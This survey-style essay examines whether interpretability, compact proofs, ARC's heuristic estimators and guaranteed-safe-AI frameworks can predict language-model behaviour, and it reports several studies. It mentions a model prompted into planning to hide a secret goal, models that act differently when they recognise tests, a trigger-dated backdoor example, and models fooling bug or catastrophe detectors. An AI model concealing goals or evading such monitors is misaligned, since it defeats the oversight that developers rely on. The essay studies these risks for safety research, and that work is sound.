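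Defenders of the approach can reply that these models have several personas, and that each still governs many answers once a cue has triggered it. This seems right, since the misaligned answers covered subjects far from the training data. But it makes prediction harder, because a developer has to know the cues as well as the personas. Someone with access to the training data could guess that a model trained on insecure code should be tested with coding prompts, but would be less likely to think of testing it with an instruction that forbids role-play.

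### Different motives for the same conduct

Training data can leave a model's motives underspecified too. If an honest character and one that merely wants to pass its evaluations would give the same answers in training, $P(y \mid x, c)$ in Bayes' rule is equal for both, and training on those answers doesn't change their relative probability. That probability would instead depend on what the model learned in pretraining and on any examples where the two characters behave differently.

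Pretraining data contains material for the worse character. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to hide its goal of making paperclips. This goal is a familiar example from writing about dangerous AI, and they think it very unlikely that later training had rewarded it. The experiment shows that the model could readily produce an assistant whose good answers conceal another motive. It does not show that Claude had such a goal in normal use, because the researchers supplied the premise.

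Developmental Cognitive Interpretability responds to this problem by using training history as evidence, in the hope of telling apart two systems that behave the same now but have different histories. In the mazes, this worked without any inspection of the network. Brown and Young have not yet demonstrated it on a language model, where they would lack several advantages. With the mazes, they could train 298 agents and test each on every pair of objects, whereas a company trains few large models and cannot list the situations they will meet. They also knew in advance that colour and shape were the relevant features. Nobody has a comparable list for character, and Brown and Young acknowledge that more complex goals may not break down into separate features whose values add up.

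## The case for mathematical guarantees built on explanations

Brown and Young's forecasts depend on having picked the right features of a goal, and outsiders mostly have to take that choice on trust. Explanations of neurons and personas also depend on the researchers' judgement. Proponents of mathematical guarantees are stricter. They trust an explanation when it helps prove a bound on what the network does, because anyone can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it.

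### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task called Max-of-K, in which a network receives K whole numbers and has to output the largest. In their main experiment there were four numbers, each between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and on average these were right on 99.92% of sequences. The aim was to prove a statement of the form

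$$\Pr_{x}\big[M(x) = \max(x)\big] \ge b$$

where $x$ is a sequence drawn at random and $M$ is one particular trained network.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes the network's weights and returns a value for $b$. The argument proves that this value never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, $b$ may be too low to be useful, but it is still a valid lower bound.

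The simplest proof is to run the network on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences and count the right answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the cases by 64, so there are about $10^{18}$ sequences of ten numbers.

Gross and colleagues then reverse-engineered the networks and found a simple mechanism. A single attention head assigns a weight to each of the four numbers, giving larger numbers more weight, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. On average, raising a number by one multiplies its weight relative to the others by 3.44. If the sequence contains 40 and three copies of 20, almost all the weight goes to 40. If it contains 40 and three copies of 39, the weight on 40 is only $3.44/(3.44+3)$, or 53%,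 so the network is still right, but a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could change its answer.

This makes it possible to check far fewer cases. The output depends on a weighted average over the four positions, and the researchers proved that a network that is right on certain simpler sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. For the sequence 12, 31, 40, 22, the simpler sequences keep 40 as the maximum and 22 at the end, and contain at most one other number, as in 12, 12, 40, 22 or 31, 31, 40, 22. The proof therefore needs to consider only combinations of three numbers. Since the order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, the proof can also assume the least favourable order without weakening the guarantee much.

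Even shorter proofs avoid considering three numbers together. They rely on the finding that a number's weight depends on its size and barely on which number comes last. They can then treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
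| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Check two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging step described below | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Two at a time, with a cheaper bound on attention | 31.6% | 2 million |

Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times less computation than brute force and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. But the guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because a bound of 95.31% allows for about 787,000 wrong sequences, whereas the networks got about 13,000 wrong on average.

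The averaging step shows where such losses come from. Suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number $y$. When $y$ is small the terms are 5 and 0, and when $y$ is large they are 0 and 5, so the margin is always 5. A proof that saves time by finding the minimum of each term separately can only guarantee a margin of 0, because it ignores that $y$ can't be small and large at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of $y$ from one term into the other before taking the minimums, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

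Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the mechanism and gave looser bounds. At a fixed length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified account of attention more closely, so a bound can also serve as a score for an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because the score improves with both the accuracy and the simplicity of the explanation. It cites later work on the method led by Wu in 2024 and Jaburi in 2025. Gross and colleagues also checked the method on 604 more networks with other values of K.

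Each guarantee covers one trained network and one distribution of inputs. In this task the distribution includes every possible input, but the result is still a bound on the average. Bounding a different network requires running the program again, and the new bound may be much lower.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

The networks' attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. The product is very nearly a single pattern, "prefer larger numbers", which is about 600 times stronger than the next one, so replacing the whole product with that pattern loses little. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately would take less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues did this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee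 worthless.

This gets worse as networks grow. Suppose a network has 10,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the errors mostly cancel, and the size of their sum is typically about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$. A proof that cannot rule out that all the errors have the same sign must allow for a sum of size 100.

To do better, the proof would have to explain why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists, because nothing in particular stops the errors from lining up. They suggest reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been trying to do this since before their paper.

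### Presuming independence

ARC's method goes back to a 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu on what they call the presumption of independence. Their heuristic arguments estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated, then revise the estimate when someone finds a reason to think they are related.

Suppose a circuit receives three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 when "$a$ and $b$" and "$a$ and $c$" are both true. Each condition holds a quarter of the time. If we assume the conditions are independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{16}$. If someone then points out that both conditions use $a$, we can revise the estimate to $\tfrac18$, which is correct because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

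The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* applies the same idea to a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or safe. Suppose the program reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating how often each condition holds takes about three million samples in total, while sampling until a catastrophe appears would take about $10^{18}$.

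However, the estimate is only as good as the presumption. If the second condition holds half the time that the first does, the probability is $10^{-6} \times 0.5 \times 10^{-6} = 5 \times 10^{-13}$, or 500,000 times higher, and the original calculation would not have revealed this. A heuristic argument can succeed where a proof gives nothing useful, but it does not provide a guarantee, because its best guess can be too high or too low.

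In response, ARC conjectures that whenever such an estimate is badly wrong, some structure explains the error, and explaining that structure would correct the estimate. ARC also doesn't require a person to understand the explanation, which could be as long as the network and written for an algorithm to read. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that no explanation of a large model could fit in a human mind.

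The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its estimates as mechanistic but says it has no formal definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. His example is to estimate whether numbers below $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, scoring each number +1 for even and −1 for odd. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000 numbers, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling would put the average score at $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimator starts from a presumed average of zero and changes its estimate only for the numbers it has checked, which gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

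This rule is meant for models that can recognise a test. Even if such a model has behaved well in every test, a mechanistic estimator would need a reason, found in the network, to expect the good behaviour to continue. The rule seems perverse for ordinary statistics, where a random sample is good evidence about the rest of the population.

### Estimating rare outputs

ARC chose low-probability estimation as a problem on which it could measure progress. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ARC researchers Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight sources of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each source they picked 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model ranked first with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true probabilities from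 running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each method they tested only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different source $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

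Here $p$ is the original source, $t$ is the rare token, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model outputs $t$ exactly when a certain word is present, and the word appears in one text in a million. If $q$ puts the word in half of all texts, then about 500 samples out of 1,000 will produce $t$. Each counts for $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the average over all 1,000 is about $10^{-6}$, the true probability of $t$. One of the methods changes the probability of each input token separately, and the other searches for combinations of tokens.

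The other two methods record the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate, so they don't need to find any input that produces the rare output. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each vector of activations near the end of the network into a part that points towards the rare token and a remainder. It assumes the two parts are independent, so the first part from one input can be combined with the remainder from any other. This turns 65,536 real inputs into $65{,}536^2$, or about 4.3 billion, artificial combinations, and the method counts how many of them would produce the token. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

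All four methods beat sampling, though the bell-curve method barely did. Both kinds of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition. Of these two, adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and searching for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

The methods that work by finding bad inputs beat the ones that reason from activations, contrary to ARC's hopes. Wu and Hilton still prefer the activation methods in the long run, because some bad inputs are practically impossible to find. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of doing harm. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is much the same as adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs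 that cause failures and train on them. An activation method, however, might reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the ranking depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton's main score was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score punishes false reassurance much more than false alarm. It is also undefined when the estimate is zero, as importance sampling's often was for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

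Parulekar and Liu replaced the score with one that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced a method that starts with ordinary activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, makes slightly altered copies, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round and the token appears after nine rounds, its estimated probability is $10^{-9}$. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all earlier methods on two of the three models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better kind of error for a safety audit.

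All these methods estimate a probability for one model and one precisely defined source of inputs, and none provides a bound. The same is true of Jones and colleagues' forecasts from sampled queries, although those dealt with real harmful requests. For the methods here, the behaviour was a single token and the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens, a much simpler case than an agent carrying out a plan.

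### Matching and beating random sampling

In 2025 ARC gave its programme a more specific target, the matching sampling principle. Running a network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs (10,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$) and averaging the outputs gives a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that a mechanistic estimator could use to be at least as accurate in the same time.

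ARC noticed that its first version of the principle allowed the "explanation" to simply contain the answer. To close this loophole, it now requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network from one explanation. ARC also wants the explanation to be findable, and conjectures that an algorithm that tracks the network during training could build it with no more than about as much compute as the training uses. Matching sampling is a modest aim, but ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure it can use.

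The clearest result so far came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied random-weight multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention. They estimated such a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it.

Instead, they calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Consider two units that each receive a standard normal input and replace negative values with zero. Each output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Suppose the outputs are independent, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results. Its total has a mean of $2(0.40) - 0.40 = 0.40$ and a variance of $(4 + 1)(0.34) = 1.7$. The calculation then treats that total as approximately normal and moves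 on to the next layer.

Errors arise because units that share inputs are not independent and the totals are not exactly normal. The researchers correct for this by also tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances and goes on to describe finer departures from a normal distribution. These revisions to the presumption of independence are worked out in advance. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but gives a better estimate in wide enough networks.

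Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough accuracy target, their method's running time grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor of the network's width. The proof covers a class of smooth activation functions. It averages over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower on networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

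The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%. Random sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no generalisation rule to predict. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random. An outside review, *ARC's research agenda*, describes the random-network result as the programme's one concrete achievement. That is a little harsh, since ARC had also reported methods for several purely mathematical problems and partial progress on a network with one trained layer.

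An ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a trained network and feeding it to an estimator, and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag". Studying only the finished weights may also be hopeless in principle. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it outputs, and training might hide a network's workings in the same way. ARC therefore wants to record structure while it forms, much as researchers in singular learning theory do for other reasons.

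### Guaranteed safe AI

A bound on a network's outputs is useful only if someone has said which outputs are harmful, and whether an output is harmful often depends on what happens after the network acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a three-part framework that accounts for these effects. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or that its probability of failing to do so is below some limit.

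For a warehouse robot that must not hit anyone, the world model might assume that the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and that people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. At top speed, the robot needs half a second and half a metre to stop, and a person could come 0.75 metres closer in that time. A verifier that makes the robot brake whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres can prove that it will stop in time, ignoring any reaction delay.

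This proof required no knowledge of the neural network that drives the robot, because the world model and the specification describe the robot's surroundings, and the verifier checks each action instead of the network that chose it. Proving something about the network itself, such as that it will never choose a dangerous action, requires understanding its internals. Checking individual actions works only if someone can define the danger in terms of the action and check for it quickly enough.

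Interpretability can also help by replacing the network with a program. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated system that studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same task. The researchers then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far larger than those in training. Unlike the Max-of-K proofs, this proof covers all inputs, but it applies only to the program, and the original network might still fail on large numbers. The speaker calls the work a toy example. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition was similarly precise, but nobody has converted a whole language model into a program this way.

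### Specifying harm and modelling the world

The robot's guarantee covers every situation its world model allows, and no others. If a wet floor outside that model halved its braking, the robot would take one second and one metre to stop, and would need 2.5 metres of clearance instead of 1.25. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but the robot could hit someone.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that this problem is insurmountable for the risks people care about most. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data on the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades. Another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same point about biology. Scientists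 still don't know what much of human RNA does, and the speaker compares building a model good enough for these proofs to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

In a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an advocate of provably safe AI agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He expects that within a decade adversaries will be much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics, so the past difficulty of verification may be a poor guide. Better mathematics would certainly make proofs easier to find. But Dickson's stronger argument is that the necessary measurements of the world are missing, and better mathematics would not by itself supply them.

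ARC, by contrast, does not require a complete model of the world. It accepts learning about the world from ordinary samples, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, and reserves its stricter rules for the network. ARC reasons that training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to fool them. This is sensible for inputs from ordinary users, but less so for those from attackers, who choose inputs because developers did not expect them.

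Specifying harm is at least as difficult. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as "GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs". This definition is precise enough for mathematics, but a guarantee would then apply to GPT-4's answers instead of the bugs, and a capable model might learn to write bugs that GPT-4 misses. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could fool the detector. ARC's researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to, and sees a real technical problem in distinguishing a model that improves the world from one that only persuades its user that it has.

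These objections are much weaker where people have already written the rules down. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, and much of computer security concerns whether a program meets a written specification. In such fields a guarantee could be precise and useful, though it would not show that the same system is safe when it talks to people.

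### Cost and competition

The Max-of-K networks have about 8,300 parameters, whereas leading language models have many billions. They also have one layer and no MLP, so errors could compound very little. Even for networks this small, the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy far below the true one. Sharkey and colleagues also consider current interpretability methods far from what formal verification would need. Chip designers have long faced a milder version of this problem, so they prove that small components are correct but rely on randomised tests for the whole design.

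ARC proposes to address this by building the explanation during training, which it conjectures would at most roughly double the compute required. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can avoid the problem of the network's size by checking its outputs instead, for instance by having an AI write software together with a proof that the software is correct. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports that idea but argues that it can't replace making general AI systems safe, because developers who produced only verified tools would lose out to those who sold general systems.

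*Provably Safe AI* proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as a company may not sell a drug without quantitative evidence of its safety. Verified systems would then no longer be at a disadvantage, because every developer would have to meet the same requirement. But drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials on people, which is much closer to testing than to proof. A law modelled on drug regulation would more likely require bounds of the $3/n$ kind than a proof about the network.

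## Whether internals seen on familiar inputs predict behaviour on new ones

Probes, persona vectors and most reverse-engineering start from activations that researchers record on inputs they already have. These findings help with prediction only if they still hold on inputs nobody has tried. They should also add something to what a developer could learn with less effort from the network's outputs or training settings.

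Networks that give the same outputs on every familiar input may still differ in their activations, and those differences could reveal how each network will behave on new inputs. The main reason to doubt this is that a component can do one job on familiar inputs and another on new ones. Several groups have now tested the idea by making predictions and checking them.

### Networks that count and networks that nest

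Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The design resembles Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, but here the aim was to forecast which rule a network had learned instead of changing it. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. A network that counts accepts the string if

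$$o(n) = c(n)$$

A network that checks nesting also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j$$

The two rules agreed on every training string, so either one gave perfect answers.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | accept | accept | yes |
| "((()" | reject | reject | yes |
| "())(" | accept | reject | no |

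The last string has two brackets of each kind, but after three symbols it has closed two and opened only one.

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and the strength of weight decay. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. All 270 networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings like those used in training. They then gave the networks 1,000 strings like "())(".

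Sixty-six networks accepted all of these strings, so they were counting. Only three rejected all of them, although 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 followed neither rule and instead accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They could not have been doing this on familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept about half of those that a network should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up this crude rule early in training, then learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others.

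### Forecasting the rule from attention

To make a forecast, Li and colleagues looked at each attention head's weights at the end of a string, just before the network answers. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by then. In "())())", which is a familiar kind of string because it has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the violations are at positions 3, 5 and 6. A head tracks violations on this string if each of those three positions gets more attention than any of positions 1, 2 and 4, or if each gets less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

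A network with a hierarchical head was expected to follow the nesting rule on new strings, and it usually did. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings, which was the cut-off for counting a network as following the rule. But only 68% of the networks that passed this cut-off had a hierarchical head. The other 32% had presumably learned to check nesting in a way that looking for these heads doesn't reveal.

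Li and colleagues also compared predictors on networks they had not used for fitting. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Information used | Random networks held out | One training setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

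On a random selection of networks, internals were a worse predictor of behaviour on new inputs than the training settings, which are known before training begins. For example, one-layer networks made up a third of the population and none of them learned to nest, so the number of layers was enough to predict the result for that third.

Internals predicted better than the settings in the second column, but the settings could hardly have done better there because all 30 networks in each held-out group had the same depth and weight decay. The networks differed only in their random seeds and the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule. The result does show that internals can help to tell apart networks that came out differently by chance. In each setting where multilayer networks had learned a mixture of behaviours, the median network without a hierarchical head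 scored no better on the nesting rule than the bottom quarter of networks with one. The problem of telling such networks apart also arises with D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, which differed only in their seeds.

The forecast is also coarse. One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads, so this method groups the 18 networks that relied on the first symbol with those that counted, even though the two groups disagreed on about 55% of the new strings.

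Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" became "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb to the front or the one that belongs to the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

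All 79 models were trained with the same settings and had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. The predictive pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that, in at least 80% of familiar sentences, put more than a fifth of its attention on the main-clause verb just before the model began its question. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of them followed the main-clause rule. Of all the models that followed the rule, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the rule, as did 8 of the 20 without it. Guessing "main clause" every time would therefore have been correct for 53 models (67%), and using the head to predict would have been slightly better, with 57 correct (72%).

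### Heads that work against the rule they predict

An obvious explanation for these forecasts is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any pattern in its attention.

The hierarchical heads were mainly of two kinds. A violation-detecting head always puts more attention on violations. A sign-matching head does so only when the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise puts more attention on the other positions. Both kinds were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. But flattening attention made networks with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting the new strings, and made networks with sign-matching heads better at it. The sign-matching heads had therefore been suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that a network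 would follow it.

A component can predict a behaviour while working against it, just as large brakes are a good sign that a car is fast even though they slow it down. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay, which tends to remove leftovers, made them more common.

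A detail in the paper's appendix weakens the finding somewhat. The opposite effects appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar strings, the only information a forecaster would have, flattening attention tended to make networks worse at nesting for both kinds of head. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. None of the violation-detecting heads switched the other way.

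The most important result for reverse-engineering is that ablating attention by flattening it lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. If so, a component whose removal changes nothing on ordinary inputs could still matter a great deal on unusual ones.

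In the question-formation models, removing the predictive heads barely changed behaviour on either kind of sentence. These heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule they helped to predict.

### Using a known mechanism to check an answer

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the features that cause the model's answers predict best under changed conditions. The study mostly used one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether its answer to each input was correct.

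The study used five tasks. The model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a short story, say whether a price lies between two limits, name the country that a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from the standard MMLU test, or hide its knowledge of Harry Potter as instructed. Earlier research had worked out the algorithm that models use for the first two tasks, but only part of it for the others.

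Huang and colleagues located the steps of these algorithms with interchange interventions. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy part of its activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm implies. Suppose the first input is "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". In the second, Carl and Dana are working and Carl gives the book, so the answer is "Dana". According to the proposed algorithm, the model works out the answer's position (first for Anna, second for Dana) and then looks up the name in that position. If researchers copy only the position from the second run into the first, the model should answer "Ben".

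The position may not correspond to any single neuron, so the method searches for a set of directions in the activations that carries it. If the rows of $Q$ are these directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, the altered activations are

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The formula replaces the base run's components along those directions with the source run's and keeps the rest of the base run unchanged. For example, if $r_{\text{base}} = (2, 5)$, $r_{\text{source}} = (-3, 1)$ and the only direction in $Q$ is $(1, 0)$, then $r_{\text{new}} = (-3, 5)$. Training adjusts $Q$ to make the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

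Counterfactual simulation uses the same operation to check a new answer. Suppose the model reads a story in an unfamiliar format and answers with the first name. The researchers copy the position from this run into the model's runs on ten other stories that it answered correctly. If the model is using its normal algorithm, it should now give the first name in all ten. If it does so in nine, the score is 0.9 and the original answer is probably right. If it does so in only five, the model probably reached its original answer in some other way, so that answer is less reliable.

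Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier to identify the position from the directions in $Q$, then uses the classifier's confidence to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the model has probably worked out the position properly, whereas a probability of 0.55 means the activations lie close to the boundary between "first" and "second", so the answer is more doubtful.

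Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the words in its answer, and with ordinary probes trained to recognise correct answers. On familiar inputs, the confidence measure and the probes often did just as well. For the price task, a probe on the last word of the prompt had an AUC of 0.955, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency symbol changed, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856.

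Across the ten kinds of changed input, counterfactual simulation improved average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods and came first on eight. The gains were very uneven, as the seven kinds in the table show. The middle column gives the result of the best earlier method for each change, which nobody could have picked in advance.

| Task and change | Best earlier method | Counterfactual simulation |
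|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Cities: different examples in the prompt | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: an added distracting option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| Cities: another language | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.860 |

The method helped most where researchers knew the model's algorithm. On MMLU, the proposed mechanism covers how the model selects an option, but not the law or algebra needed to decide which option is right. Even on familiar MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than the method.

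Counterfactual simulation's advantage over the model's confidence in predicting mistakes grew as conditions became more unusual. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. When both were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the two methods predicted its mistakes equally well, each with an AUC of 0.93. When both were in Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

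These results are strong, but they aren't forecasts of what the model will do. Counterfactual simulation can only judge whether an answer is right after the model has given it, and Apollo's deception probes have the same limit. Counterfactual simulation also requires a task with a known method of solution, and nobody has a comparable method for honesty. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that left their task's method intact.

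### Simplified models that stop matching

Both studies looked for one pattern or variable in an otherwise unchanged network. A fuller explanation usually requires simplifying the network first, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified networks still behave like the originals on new inputs.

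Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on text made of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which closing bracket comes next, and they were scored on brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. To make this prediction, an attention head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by comparing two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, which each have 32 dimensions in these models.

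Friedman and colleagues collected an attention head's queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the four directions that captured most of their variation. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On bracket patterns absent from training, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have predicted failures that did not happen.

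Another simplification was wrong in the opposite direction and would have made the network look more reliable than it was. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the position it favoured most, instead of spreading a little elsewhere. This version matched the original on new patterns but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified model did slightly better.

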